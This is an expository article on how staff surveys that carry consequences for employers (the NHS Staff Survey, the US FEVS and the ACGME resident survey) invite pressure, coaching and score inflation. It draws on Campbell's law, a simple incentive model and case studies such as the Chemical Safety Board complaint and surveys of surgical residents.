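# Pressure, coaching and inflated scores in staff surveys that carry consequences for the employer

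## Staff surveys that carry consequences for the employer

A staff survey is a questionnaire about working life, typically covering workload, managers, safety and whether staff would recommend the organisation to a friend. Most employers use it as a management tool. Staff answer in confidence, and leaders look at the averages for low scores that may point to a problem in a particular department. An employer that uses the survey this way has little to gain from a falsely high score, because it would mainly be misleading itself.

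The same averages can have consequences for the employer when an outsider acts on them. A regulator may use them to choose which employers to inspect, or an accreditor to decide whether a training programme can continue. An *accountability-linked survey* is any staff survey whose results affect the employer's ranking, funding, accreditation or regulatory treatment. A *mandated survey* is one that a law or regulator requires an employer to hold. Surveys are often both, but a legislature can order a survey without attaching any consequences to the result. *Campbell's law*, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is the general worry that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts what it monitors.

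### The NHS Staff Survey

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides most hospital, ambulance, mental health and community care through trusts, which are public bodies with their own boards. Every trust must take part in the NHS Staff Survey each autumn. NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, owns the survey, and the charity Picker coordinates it. In the 2025 round, 766,285 of the 1.5 million people invited responded, a rate of 49%, according to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement*.

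Each trust hires an outside contractor to collect the answers. The contractor keeps the individual questionnaires and gives the trust only summaries, according to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2026 NHS Staff Survey Guidance for Participating Organisations*. Each trust's results are then published. NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England* describes the results as aimed predominantly at NHS organisations that want to improve staff experience, but the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, also uses them to help decide whom, where and what to inspect.

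The heavier consequences come through the NHS Oversight Framework. NHS England scores each trust on a list of measures, averages the scores and places the trust in a segment from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Annex B of NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* lists four scored measures from the Staff Survey, all of which apply to every trust.

| Measure | Part of the framework | What staff answer questions about |
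|---|---|---|
| Advocacy rate | Experience of care | Whether they would recommend the trust as an employer and for care |
| Raising concerns sub-score | Patient safety | Whether they feel safe speaking up, and whether the trust would act |
| Engagement theme score | People | Motivation, involvement and advocacy |
| Staff standards score | People | Line management, wellbeing, violence, sexual safety, racism and flexible working |

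For most trusts the first and last of these are new. NHS England's *Section one*, part of the technical annex for 2025/26, lists that year's scored metrics and includes an advocacy score for ambulance trusts only. National patient surveys leave out ambulance patients, so NHS England used the opinions of ambulance staff instead. That score combined three questions: whether care of patients is the organisation's top priority, whether the respondent would recommend it as a place to work, and whether they would be happy with its care for a friend or relative. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, reported that the 2026/27 rate combines only the last two.

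Advocacy in effect counts twice, because it is also one of the three parts of the engagement score. NHS England extended the advocacy measure to all trusts at a time when scores on it were falling. Advocacy was one of two sub-scores, out of the survey's 21, that worsened in 2025, according to NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026). The share of staff who would recommend their organisation as a place to work fell from 61% to 58%.

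The staff standards score draws on more than two dozen questions, several of them about the respondent's immediate manager. A poor score can also hurt a trust in a second way, when NHS England's regional teams rate the capability of its leadership. They start from the board's assessment of itself, and NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Standards FAQs* (2026) warn that a poor score, for instance one in the bottom quarter, can count as evidence against a board that has rated itself well. The FAQs say the consequences are meant to make boards take staff experience as seriously as their other key metrics. This is a fair argument, because a board that answers to the centre for waiting times and deficits, but to nobody for how it treats its staff, will probably give its staff less attention.

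The methodology manual for NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* gives nearly all measures equal weight in a trust's average score. About 35 measures apply to an acute hospital trust and about 18 to an ambulance trust, so the four survey measures make up more than a tenth of an acute trust's score and more than a fifth of an ambulance trust's. NHS England recalculates segments every quarter but has new survey data only once a year, so each autumn's answers count for four quarters. It ranks trusts in public league tables, first by segment and then by average score.

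The lowest-rated trusts, those in segment 3 or 4 with a weak capability rating, face the most intensive scrutiny, and NHS England calls the use of its enforcement powers "highly likely". It can also restrict the pay of very senior managers, which gives executives a personal interest in the outcome. Trusts at the top of the scale can gain freedoms, including more say over capital spending. A poor survey result could not cause the most serious of these consequences by itself, but it can help put a trust in a worse category.

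### The Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey

The American counterpart began as research in the late 1970s, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency, started surveying federal employees to study the effects of the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. In *Understanding the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey*, Hausser (2018) describes how two later statutes changed the survey's role. A 2002 act required OPM to design metrics for assessing how well agencies manage their people, including how well they hold managers accountable. The defence authorisation act for 2004 then required every agency to survey its employees each year about leadership and their satisfaction at work, and to post the results on its website unless the agency's head judged that this would harm national security.

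OPM met the requirement with one government-wide survey, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), for which the research firm Westat collected the data. Agency leaders received reports with their scores, rankings and trends on an index of employee engagement. In some agencies, reports could cover single work units if at least ten people there had answered, so even a fairly junior manager might have their own score. Until OPM cancelled the survey in 2025, the non-profit Partnership for Public Service also used the data for its Best Places to Work rankings of federal agencies, and congressional committees used the results in their oversight.

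A low FEVS score mostly harmed an agency's reputation. By Hausser's account, the two statutes require measurement and publication, and she describes no penalty for scoring badly. An NHS trust faces much harsher consequences, but a poor reputation may still matter to an agency head who has to recruit staff and answer to a committee. Hausser also cautions that the results "provide a viewpoint" and that users should always read them alongside other information, advice that is easy to ignore when agencies are ranked.

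### The ACGME resident survey

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits US residencies, where doctors train in a specialty after medical school, and fellowships, where they train in a subspecialty. Trainees in every programme complete ACGME's survey between January and April. They answer questions about working hours, supervision, teaching and whether they can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. ACGME's *Resident/Fellow and Faculty Surveys* states that the survey's purpose is to monitor training and give early warning that a programme may be breaking accreditation requirements. At least 70% of a programme's trainees must respond. Otherwise, the programme receives no report, and ACGME flags it to the Review Committee that decides on accreditation in its specialty.

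This survey has a small audience, but it differs from others because the Review Committee, which uses the results, can close the programme down. The programme sees only aggregate figures. ACGME reserves the right to publish summary data, but only in a form that identifies no programme.

*Reasons for Data-Prompted Site Visits* (2021), a study of accreditation files, covered every programme that a Review Committee sent inspectors to between January 2015 and March 2020 because of its annual data. There were 312, out of more than 12,000 accredited programmes. Poor results on the resident survey were the most common reason for a visit. The committees cited them in 276 cases, and in 154, about half of the total, they gave no other reason.

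Among the 98 programmes that had more than one such visit, over half changed their programme director, compared with 7% of those visited once. Not every departure was a dismissal; the recorded reasons include personal choice. By March 2020 the committees had withdrawn accreditation from six of the 312 programmes, while roughly three-quarters held the ordinary status of continued accreditation. Under the rules in ACGME's *Program Coordinator Handbook* (2026), a programme with a warning may not request a permanent increase in trainee numbers, and one on probation must disclose that status in writing to every applicant it invites to interview. A programme that loses accreditation can take no new residents, and the subspecialty programmes that depend on it lose their accreditation too.

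Two findings from the same study suggest that the survey mostly picks up real problems. Inspectors confirmed the committee's concerns in about 70% of the programmes visited once and in more than 90% of those visited repeatedly. Most programmes had also made changes before the inspectors arrived, most often to fix what residents had complained about, which is how a survey with consequences should work. However, the inspectors checked all of a committee's concerns, not only those from the survey. They also visited only programmes with bad data, so the study cannot show how many programmes had good scores that they did not deserve.

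Directors seem to fear the survey more than these numbers warrant. The Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine (AAIM), which represents teaching departments in that specialty, prepared its *FAQs* (2026) for directors with the Review Committee's help. The *FAQs* stress that an unfavourable survey does not automatically lead to a citation, the formal finding that a programme has broken a requirement. The committee considers how bad the result is, whether it has happened before and whether other data point the same way, and it allows for the noise in small programmes' results. Fewer than 5% of internal medicine programmes currently have any citation. Directors still report stress over the survey, and they give its bearing on accreditation as one reason. Their fear is understandable because they could lose a great deal, even if the chance of that is low.

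Residents also stand to lose, because they need an accredited programme in which to finish their training. An honest complaint could therefore harm the resident who makes it. Staff have a *shared stake* when they themselves lose if their employer scores badly, and they may inflate their answers without anyone telling them to. The stake is weaker in the other two surveys. A nurse's career, for example, does not depend on her trust's segment the way a resident's depends on accreditation.

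### Encouragement, pressure, coaching and inflation

In all three surveys, the organisation that faces the consequences of a low score also helps to get staff to respond. NHS trusts publicise the survey to their own staff. Federal agencies could monitor response rates by component during the survey and follow up where they were low. ACGME went furthest, stating in its guidance to programmes that it did not notify or remind residents and left this to the programme (ACGME, 2022).

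Someone has to encourage staff to respond, because a low response rate can lead to *nonresponse bias*, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Much of the contact between managers and staff about a survey is therefore legitimate. The terms below are meant to identify illegitimate contact.

**Honest encouragement** means urging people to take part while leaving them free to decline or to answer as they like. For example, the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre allows trusts to remind staff that only the contractor sees their answers, set aside working time for the questionnaire and offer everyone a free coffee. It is warier of prize draws for individuals, because staff may conclude that the employer can see who has answered, and it strongly advises trusts not to present a high response rate as a "good result".

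**Response pressure** is anything a manager says or does that makes staff feel they must take part or answer favourably. For example, a ward manager might announce that anyone who has not finished the survey by Friday will have to explain why. This is pressure even if she does not mention the answers or intend a threat.

**Coaching** is telling staff, openly or by hint, which answers to give. It can be hard to distinguish from legitimate explanation. The ACGME survey asks whether "non-physician obligations" compromise residents' education, and AAIM encourages directors to explain that the phrase refers to tasks such as moving patients around the hospital or drawing routine blood samples. That explanation clarifies the question, but a director who adds that residents in this programme hardly ever do such work has hinted at the answer. AAIM advises directors to urge residents to answer honestly.

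**Score inflation** is a rise in the survey score beyond any real improvement in what the survey is meant to measure. It is a property of the result, whereas pressure and coaching are kinds of conduct. Suppose satisfaction with flexible working at a trust rises by ten points in a year, and six of those points come from a new rota that gives more people the shifts they ask for. Those six points are **real improvement**, and the other four are inflation, unless they are due to chance. In practice nobody observes this split directly, so estimating it requires an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same thing that carries no consequences. An example is the same question put to the same staff by researchers who will not name the trust.

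Pressure does not always inflate scores, because staff may ignore a manager's hints, or resent them and mark the employer down. Scores can also be inflated without pressure, either because staff share the employer's stake in the result or because unhappy staff have stopped responding. A leaked email that tells staff how to answer is therefore good evidence of coaching, but the score may not have changed as a result. An implausible jump in a score does not by itself show that any manager pressured staff.

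## Why consequences distort the answers

Donald Campbell set out his law in a 1970s paper on how governments could find out whether their social programmes worked. He took seriously the evidence that using an indicator to make decisions can corrupt it and distort the activity it measures, but he admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal.

One of Campbell's examples is Chicago, where officials guarded elections with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

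Some police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. An easy way to falsify this figure was to delay recording a complaint until they had solved the case. Burglars caught in the act could also get lighter sentences by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, which damaged justice as well as the figure. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell drew on, believed that many of these confessions were false. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test.

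Campbell also predicted that once respondents knew what an opinion survey was for, local organisations would campaign for particular answers, much as parties campaign for votes, and that something like ballot-box stuffing would occur. He advised evaluators to leave questions about supervisors out of their surveys, partly for moral reasons and partly, he confessed, out of cowardice, because administrators who fear for their careers can sabotage an evaluation. The NHS staff standards score, by contrast, relies partly on questions about the respondent's manager. Leaving them out would also have had a drawback, because a good or bad manager makes a large difference to working life.

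Campbell's law goes further than *Goodhart's law*, although writers often treat the two as the same. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, also in the 1970s, claimed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Suppose that NHS trusts whose staff recommend them as employers also tend to keep their staff. Goodhart's law predicts that this link will weaken once managers aim at the recommendation rate, even if nobody behaves badly. Campbell's law adds that the trust itself may get worse, for instance because staff learn that frank answers are unwelcome. This is the greater danger for a staff survey, which is one of the few ways employees can complain anonymously.

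### What school tests add

The idea of score inflation comes from research on school tests, much of it by the American education researcher Daniel Koretz. A test samples a small part of a subject, so pupils can get better at that part without getting better at the rest. A staff survey has the same weakness, because it uses a few dozen questions to represent all of working life. Koretz groups the ways teachers respond to pressure for higher scores, and the main groups also apply to surveys, though not perfectly.

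| Response | In a school | In a staff survey | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gains | Teachers teach more, or teach better | The employer fills vacancies or mends an unpopular rota | It rises because work has improved |
| Shifted effort | Teachers move time to the topics on the test | Managers concentrate on matters that the scored questions cover | It rises for good reason on those questions, but overstates the whole if other things get worse |
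| Coaching | Teachers drill the formats and quirks of one test | Managers tell staff, openly or by hint, which answers to give | It is inflated |
| Cheating | Teachers supply or change answers | Somebody completes or alters other people's questionnaires | It is inflated |

Shifted effort is the hardest of these to judge. According to NHS Employers, the staff standards score gives equal weight to six standards. The line management standard is based on ten questions, but the sexual safety standard is based on one, about how often in the past year the respondent was the target of unwanted sexual behaviour at work. That question therefore accounts for a sixth of the score. A board that responds by tackling harassment is doing what the standard is meant to encourage. But a manager who discouraged staff from reporting such behaviour in the survey would also raise the score more than by influencing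 any other answer, and would probably do the most harm.

Another question asks whether the respondent has had an appraisal in the past 12 months. A trust could hold hundreds of hurried appraisals in September, just before the survey, and its staff would truthfully answer yes. The trust would gain less from this because two further questions ask whether the appraisal set clear objectives and left the respondent feeling valued.

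Coaching differs more between school tests and staff surveys. Pupils do not know the answers in advance, so a teacher has to spend weeks preparing a class for a particular test, and much of that preparation is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly cheating. An employee already knows whether she would recommend her employer, so a manager who wants a different answer can only ask, hint or threaten. Coaching on a survey therefore takes less effort than coaching for a test, and is closer to cheating.

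Scores can become inflated even without formal penalties. Koretz told Tes, a British education magazine, that the more pressure people perceive to raise scores, the more likely they are to change their behaviour. The first study to measure score inflation, which he and three colleagues published in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced none of the concrete sanctions that later became common. The US federal survey, where a low score mostly hurt an agency's reputation, could in principle have produced inflation in the same way.

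### The manager's choice

A simple model helps to show when a manager will inflate. Leaving chance aside:

reported score = true state + inflation

The regulator sees only the survey score. A manager with limited time can raise it by improving the workplace or by pressuring or coaching staff to answer more favourably.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of choice for workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The version here treats inflation as one of the tasks, but unlike the others, it has no value to the regulator.

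Suppose a manager has 100 hours to spend. Each point on the reported score is worth *w* to her. Each point of real improvement is worth *v* to her for its own sake, because she cares about her staff or wants them to stay.

- Spent on the workplace, the hours produce *a* points of real improvement, of which a share *d* shows up in the next survey. Her payoff is *a*(*dw* + *v*).
- Spent on the answers, they produce *b* points of inflation at an expected penalty of *p*, which covers both the risk of exposure and her own discomfort. Her payoff is *bw* − *p*.

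Inflation is the better choice when the second payoff is larger. If *b* is greater than *ad*, that happens once *w* exceeds (*av* + *p*) / (*b* − *ad*). Otherwise, no stake is high enough to make it happen.

As an invented example, suppose a manager can spend 100 hours either on real improvement, which yields two points but only one in time for the survey, or on inflating the answers, which yields three. Suppose also that each real point is worth 1 to her for its own sake, and that the expected penalty for inflation is 2. The tipping point is then a reward of (2 + 2) / (3 − 1) = 2 per point of survey score. She fixes the rota if the reward is lower than that and inflates the answers if it is higher.

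Inflation is therefore most attractive when it is easy (a high *b*), hard to detect (a low *p*) and quicker to bring rewards than real improvement (a low *d*). Staff surveys meet all three conditions. A remark in a team meeting takes little effort, and the contractor that holds an NHS trust's questionnaires is not there to hear it. A recruitment drive that starts in June may not reduce workloads before the autumn survey.

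The model assumes that the person with an incentive to raise the score also has the opportunity to do so, and this simplification probably matters a good deal. In a large employer, the chief executive has the most to gain from a better score, but hundreds of ward or team managers talk to the staff, and each can move the average only slightly. For a ward manager, *w* is close to zero unless someone above her sets a target for her own unit. Campbell described a similar case from the Vietnam war, in which senior officers passed the pressure for a high count of enemy dead down to commanders in the field. Reports on small work units, like those some federal managers received, make it easier to pass pressure down.

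### Staff who inflate without a manager

Respondents can also choose to inflate scores themselves, because they share the employer's stake in the result. A medical resident who thinks her programme is poor can say so, hoping the accreditor will force it to improve, or she can answer favourably to protect its accreditation. Two things seem likely to push her towards answering favourably.

The incentive to inflate answers depends partly on the size of the group. In a programme with 20 residents, one person's answers make up 5% of the average. In a trust with 4,000 respondents, they make up 0.025%, so a nurse who inflates her answers to protect the trust has almost no effect on its score, though she may still do it out of loyalty. Timing also matters, because a sanction could hurt a resident this year, while any repairs may come after she has left.

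Consequences can also lower scores. Campbell expected exaggerated complaints as well as coaxed praise, and staff in a pay dispute might rate their employer lower if they know that a regulator will read the result. Consequences give respondents a reason to answer strategically, and whether scores rise or fall depends on what those respondents want.

When staff inflate their scores because they share the employer's stake in the result, there is no email or witness to show it. Nor do they need to be very dishonest, because "would you recommend this programme?" is a matter of judgement, and a person can resolve her doubts in the programme's favour. A rule that stops managers from discussing the survey would not prevent this.

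### What a higher score is worth to an NHS trust

The strength of a manager's incentive also depends on how the regulator turns answers into consequences. NHS England has four standard ways to turn a result into a metric score between 1.00 (best) and 4.00 (worst). Three use a target, a minimum or fixed bands. The fourth, called "even spread", sets no standard. The best trust scores 1.00, the worst scores 4.00, and the rest score in between according to their percentile rank.

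NHS England's 2025/26 specification scored all three of that year's survey measures by rank in this way, comparing trusts on engagement and on raising concerns only with others of the same type. The rule for 2026/27 is less certain. When the year's first league tables came out in September 2026, the public specification on the web page for NHS England's *NHS oversight framework* (2026) still covered the previous year's metrics. The methodology manual also states a preference for targets and bands where possible, because they show improvement more readily. The example below uses invented data and assumes the even spread still applies.

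Suppose that acute trusts' scores on one survey measure, marked out of ten, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. A trust in the middle has a metric score of 2.50. If its survey score rises by 0.1, or 0.4 of a standard deviation, through improvement or inflation, it moves from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Its metric score improves by almost half a point, to about 2.03, on a scale three points long. The effect is largest in the middle, where trusts' scores are closest together. The same gain would improve the metric score of a trust already two standard deviations above the average by only about 0.04.

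NHS England then averages the scores across 35 metrics, so the middling trust's gain improves its overall score by only about 0.013. The 35 appear to include six unscored indicators, and dividing by the other 29 gives 0.016. If one campaign produced the same gain on all four survey measures, the overall score would improve by 0.05 or 0.06. Segment 2 runs from 1.94 to 2.33, so most trusts would stay in the same segment.

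For some trusts the incentive is much stronger:

- **Rankings on a single measure.** The dashboard ranks trusts on individual metrics as well as overall, according to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* guide to the league tables. Among about 130 acute trusts, the gain in the example is worth some 20 places on that one measure. In the middle of the overall table it would be worth perhaps one or two.
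- **Trusts next to a threshold.** An average of 2.34 puts a trust in segment 3 and an average of 2.33 puts it in segment 2, so a gain of 0.01 can be enough.
- **Trusts with few metrics.** Ambulance trusts have about half as many as acute trusts, and there are only around ten of them to rank.

Evidence from schools suggests that people respond to thresholds. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) studied New York's high school exit exams, which schools marked themselves. They estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores close to the pass marks. The effect should be weaker for trusts, because managers cannot know in October where their trust's average will fall the following year, whereas a teacher marking an exam can see exactly how many points the student needs. The boundary between segments 2 and 3 is also irrelevant to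 many trusts, because NHS England does not allow a trust in financial deficit to rise above segment 3. In the last quarter of 2025/26, this rule applied to 108 trusts, roughly half of them.

NHS England's figures give some support to the point about ambulance trusts. Its *NHS Oversight Framework* summary for that quarter lists three trusts whose average scores changed by far more than chance would explain. North East Ambulance Service improved by 0.45 points and East Midlands Ambulance Service deteriorated by 0.47, and NHS England attributed both changes to staff survey measures. The third, a community trust, lost 0.95 points through its finances and survey results combined. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated these results, but they show that one autumn's survey can move the overall score of a trust with few metrics by more than the width of a segment.

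Ranking also puts an honest trust at a disadvantage when others inflate their scores. If every other trust inflates its score by 0.1 and the middling trust in the example stays honest, it drops to the 34th percentile and its metric score worsens to 2.97, although nothing about working there has changed. If it inflates its score too, every trust returns to its original rank. A fixed target would avoid this problem but create one more threshold.

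NHS England leaves some patient safety indicators unscored because a poor figure could simply reflect a more open reporting culture. Its unscored measures for 2026/27 include the percentage of safety incidents that cause harm and the rate at which mental health trusts use restrictive interventions, which it did score the year before. The same reasoning applies to parts of the staff survey. NHS England scores the sexual safety question, even though a trust that persuades its staff to be frank about harassment may look worse on it than one whose staff are afraid to mention it.

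### The case for consequences

These distortions are not a reason for regulators to ignore staff surveys. A score with no consequences is easy to neglect, and there is evidence that consequences bring real improvement. England published star ratings for NHS trusts from 2000 to 2005. The University of Birmingham's *What a performance*, a sceptical commentary on the new league tables, accepts that the star ratings helped to cut hospital waiting times, though extra funding contributed. It adds that evaluations found both damaging and beneficial changes. Most American medical training programmes that faced an inspection because of their data had begun to fix problems before the inspectors arrived.

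Koretz's view of school tests also has critics. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review, the education researcher Richard Phelps rejects the claim that evidence for the benefits of testing is thin, citing his own survey of more than 800 studies. A list of rebuttals to Koretz in the Nonpartisan Education Review attributes the higher levels of score inflation to lax test security and describes the effect of coaching as modest. Even if that is right, secure handling of questionnaires would probably prevent less of the inflation in staff surveys, because a manager who cannot alter a form can still influence the person who fills it in.

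The model can include the case for consequences if the manager has a third option, spending her 100 hours on something else, such as waiting lists. In this example, that option is worth 3 to her, and the other invented numbers stay the same.

| Value of a reported point (*w*) | Other work | Real improvement | Inflation | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Neglects the staff |
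| 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Improves the workplace |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Inflates the score |

With these numbers, moderate consequences do good and severe ones do harm. Real managers would mix the three activities rather than switch between them, and their tipping points would differ. A regulator that raises the stakes should therefore expect more improvement from some employers and more inflation from others. The reported score rises in both the second and third rows, and an auditor has no records to check it against, as there are appointment records for hospital waiting times.

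## How managers press staff for favourable answers

Managers can influence survey answers in ways that range from explaining a confusing question to punishing staff who answered frankly. Between these extremes, they can remind staff of the consequences of a bad score, suggest an answer, or stand nearby while staff fill in the form. The evidence is strongest for these middle cases and weakest for punishment, where it mostly concerns what staff fear.

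### Explaining the questions

Staff often do need help. *Is the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Resident/Fellow survey* (2010), by Sticca and colleagues, found that nearly a fifth of the American surgical residents questioned had difficulty understanding ACGME's questions. AAIM tells directors in internal medicine that they can act as a "translator" for the survey's terms. It also gives them slides to which they can add their own details, and updates the slides each winter just before the survey opens.

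An honest explanation from a manager can raise a score by preventing mistaken answers. ACGME's limit of 80 working hours a week, for example, is an average over four weeks. A resident who works 90 hours in one week and 70 in each of the other three averages 75, which is within the limit, but she may report a violation if nobody has told her about the averaging.

Even a small change in how staff interpret a question can affect scores. In 2017 OPM asked federal employees whether "the workforce" had the knowledge and skills to meet the organisation's goals, and 71% answered positively. The next year it asked about "my work unit" instead, and 80% did. OPM's *Governmentwide Management Report* (2018) interprets the rise as a sign that more people understood the question, though people may simply think better of their close colleagues than of strangers. Either way, a manager who had told her team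 in 2017 to "think of us when you answer" might have raised its score by several points without suggesting any answer.

A director's help becomes coaching when she goes beyond explaining what the words in a question mean and says whether they apply locally, for instance by adding "so none of you has broken the limit". She can also coach by explaining only the questions that would make the programme look bad if misunderstood.

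A reasonable test of a manager's explanation of a survey question is whether she would still give it if she expected it to lower the score. AAIM's explanation of "non-physician obligations" seems to pass. AAIM lists tasks that residents might not have thought to count, such as scheduling and paperwork, which could prompt more complaints, but also says that doctors may occasionally do such work, which could prompt fewer.

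### Reminding staff what a bad score would cost

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but has no power to regulate. Staff morale had been poor for years. In March 2017 the Trump administration proposed to abolish the agency, along with 18 others.

Soon afterwards Tom Zoeller, senior adviser to the board's chair, Vanessa Sutherland, spoke at a staff meeting. According to an employee's anonymous complaint, he said congressional staff had told him the agency might be abolished unless its scores in the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey improved significantly. The results, released later that year, showed that employee satisfaction at the CSB had risen 22 points, the largest gain of any agency with fewer than 1,000 employees. The response rate was 89% among 43 employees, according to Government Executive's *Small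 Agency's Employees Say They Felt Pressured to Report Improved Job Satisfaction*.

The employee sent the complaint to the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who also audits the CSB. Copies went to OPM's survey team, OPM's own inspector general and the Office of Special Counsel, which takes disclosures from federal whistleblowers. According to the text quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *EPA Asked To Investigate A Federal Board Controlled By Obama Holdovers*, the complaint went to so many recipients because staff believed the EPA's inspector general favoured Sutherland.

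The employee wrote that staff took Zoeller's remark as "a direct threat to our jobs" and felt pressed to give high scores, but also that Zoeller never told anyone to raise the scores and never threatened retaliation. A second employee who had been at the meeting told Government Executive they felt the same pressure.

Sutherland denied trying to influence the answers. She said that nobody had told staff how to vote and that she couldn't know who had filled in the survey. She confirmed that Congress had said it would look at the survey, along with the agency's budget, management and investigations, and that she had told staff this. She told the Daily Caller News Foundation that in hindsight she should perhaps have been less candid.

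The two sides agree that managers told staff the survey could affect whether the agency survived, but differ on how much the managers emphasised this. Sutherland denied telling staff how to answer, but the complaint did not accuse her of that. Response pressure depends on what staff feel, so it probably did occur for at least some of them. Coaching is more doubtful. Zoeller's warning may also have been accurate, in which case staff had some right to hear it. However, a threat to close the agency is just as hard to ignore when it comes from Congress, and the managers who passed it on would also have lost their jobs if it had closed.

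Whether the scores were inflated is a separate matter, and the survey's results in the surrounding years help a little.

| Year | Responses | Response rate | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33 of 36 | 92% | Satisfaction up by about 14 points |
| 2017 | About 38 of 43 | 89% | Satisfaction up by 22 points |
| 2018 | 28 of 35 | 80% | More negative answers on 61 of 72 questions |
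| 2019 | 21 of 25 | 84% | Single questions up or down by as much as 20 points |

The high response rate in 2017 is not evidence of pressure. The Chemical Safety Board's *2016 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Interpretation of Results* (2016) shows that slightly more of the staff answered the survey in 2016, before the White House proposed to close the agency.

*Statement from CSB Chairperson Vanessa Allen Sutherland* credited the gain to the hard work of management and staff. In interviews, Sutherland pointed to new board members, new staff, more frequent meetings, an internal newsletter and a code of conduct, and noted that scores had already risen in 2016. An outside auditor, the EPA Office of Inspector General, partly supports her. Its *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* (2018) dropped an earlier criticism of how the CSB managed its staff because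 the agency had carried out 17 of 18 recommendations from OPM.

New staff could account for part of the gain. Among about 38 respondents, 22 points equals about eight people. If half of the 33 respondents in 2016 were satisfied, and the five extra respondents in 2017 were all satisfied new staff, the score would have risen by about 7 points without anyone changing their mind.

Results in an agency this small also move by chance. In the Chemical Safety Board's *2014 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey* (2014), the share of positive answers to the first question went from 69% to 50% to 63% in three years, with about 30 respondents each time. OPM's *Annual Employee Survey (AES) Report* (2019) for the CSB shows equally large swings, but the largest are the extremes among 71 questions. OPM's satisfaction index averages four questions, so it should be steadier. In 2018 the biggest rise on that index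 among agencies with fewer than 100 employees was six points. If the CSB's 22-point change was on the same index, chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

The main evidence that survey scores at the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had been inflated is their fall in 2018, when only 41% of respondents called the agency a good place to work. *Morale Cratering at Chemical Safety Board*, a press release from the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), presents the fall as support for the complaint. PEER was not neutral, because it was representing the CSB's former managing director in a dispute over his removal.

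The fall could mean that staff had stopped inflating their answers, but a bad year could also explain it. By PEER's count, the agency had about nine investigators left, down from 20 in 2015, and the White House had again proposed to abolish it. The second proposal weakens the inflation explanation, because any staff who had raised their answers to save the agency in 2017 had the same reason to do so in 2018. They may no longer have believed the threat, though, since Congress had funded the agency anyway.

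The CSB also ran an internal survey about communications in February 2018. It had no consequences outside the agency, so it is the closest thing to an audit measure. PEER (2018), in a lawsuit to obtain the written comments, said there were 39 responses. Comments published in Daily Caller News Foundation's *'This Place Is So Toxic'* were scathing about senior management. They are weak evidence about the 2017 scores, because the survey covered a different subject and unhappy staff are more likely to write comments. Some inflation in 2017 seems likely, but nobody can say how many of the 22 points it accounts for.

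It is unclear how the complaint ended. The EPA's inspector general would neither confirm nor deny receiving it. The office's June 2018 report on the CSB's management problems links low morale to uncertainty over the budget and a board member's inappropriate behaviour, but does not mention the survey. This does not mean the office dismissed the complaint, because it does not acknowledge open cases, as EPA (2018) stated in a report to Congress. The complaint remains an allegation, though Sutherland herself confirmed its central fact, that staff heard the survey would count.

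### Suggesting the answer

Better evidence that somebody tells staff what to answer comes from American surgical training, because researchers asked the residents directly. In 2009 Sticca and colleagues sent a questionnaire about the ACGME survey to the directors of every general surgery programme in the country, and 965 residents replied, about 13% of the total.

Of these residents, 35% had discussed the ACGME survey with their director or teaching staff before taking it, and 17% had received instructions on how to answer. Fourteen percent (133 residents) admitted that they had not answered truthfully.

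The 17% may include some legitimate help, since a resident could describe an explanation of the 80-hour rule as an instruction on how to answer. The 14% figure for false answers is less ambiguous, but it does not show how many were favourable or how many followed an instruction.

A second paper, *General surgery residents' views on work hours regulations* (2010), reports the same number of respondents from a survey in the same year, but uses more pointed wording. Sixteen percent of the residents said they had been told to report their working hours inaccurately, and 25% had under-reported them. Eight percent had advised other residents to report inaccurately, so some of the coaching came from colleagues, who also have a stake in the programme's accreditation.

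The low response rate makes all these percentages unreliable. If the 965 respondents had been a random sample, the figure of 17% would be accurate to within about two points, but they chose to answer and roughly 6,300 other residents did not. The true figure would be about 2% if none of those others had received instructions, and 89% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone cannot rule them out. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to have received instructions, the true figure would be about 10%.

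It is also unclear whether the figures are too high or too low. Residents with a grievance were probably keener to reply, which would make the figures too high. But the questionnaire reached residents through their programme directors, and a director who had coached them had good reason not to forward it. Some residents who replied may also have been unwilling to admit to lying, even anonymously. The study therefore shows that residents gave false answers and that many said someone had told them how to answer, but it does not show how common either was.

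The figures are also old. According to AAIM, about 80% of internal medicine programmes had at least one citation in the last year of ACGME's previous accreditation system, which ended in mid-2013, compared with fewer than 5% now. If surgery has changed similarly, directors have less to fear from an ordinary bad result than they did in 2009, and perhaps less reason to coach.

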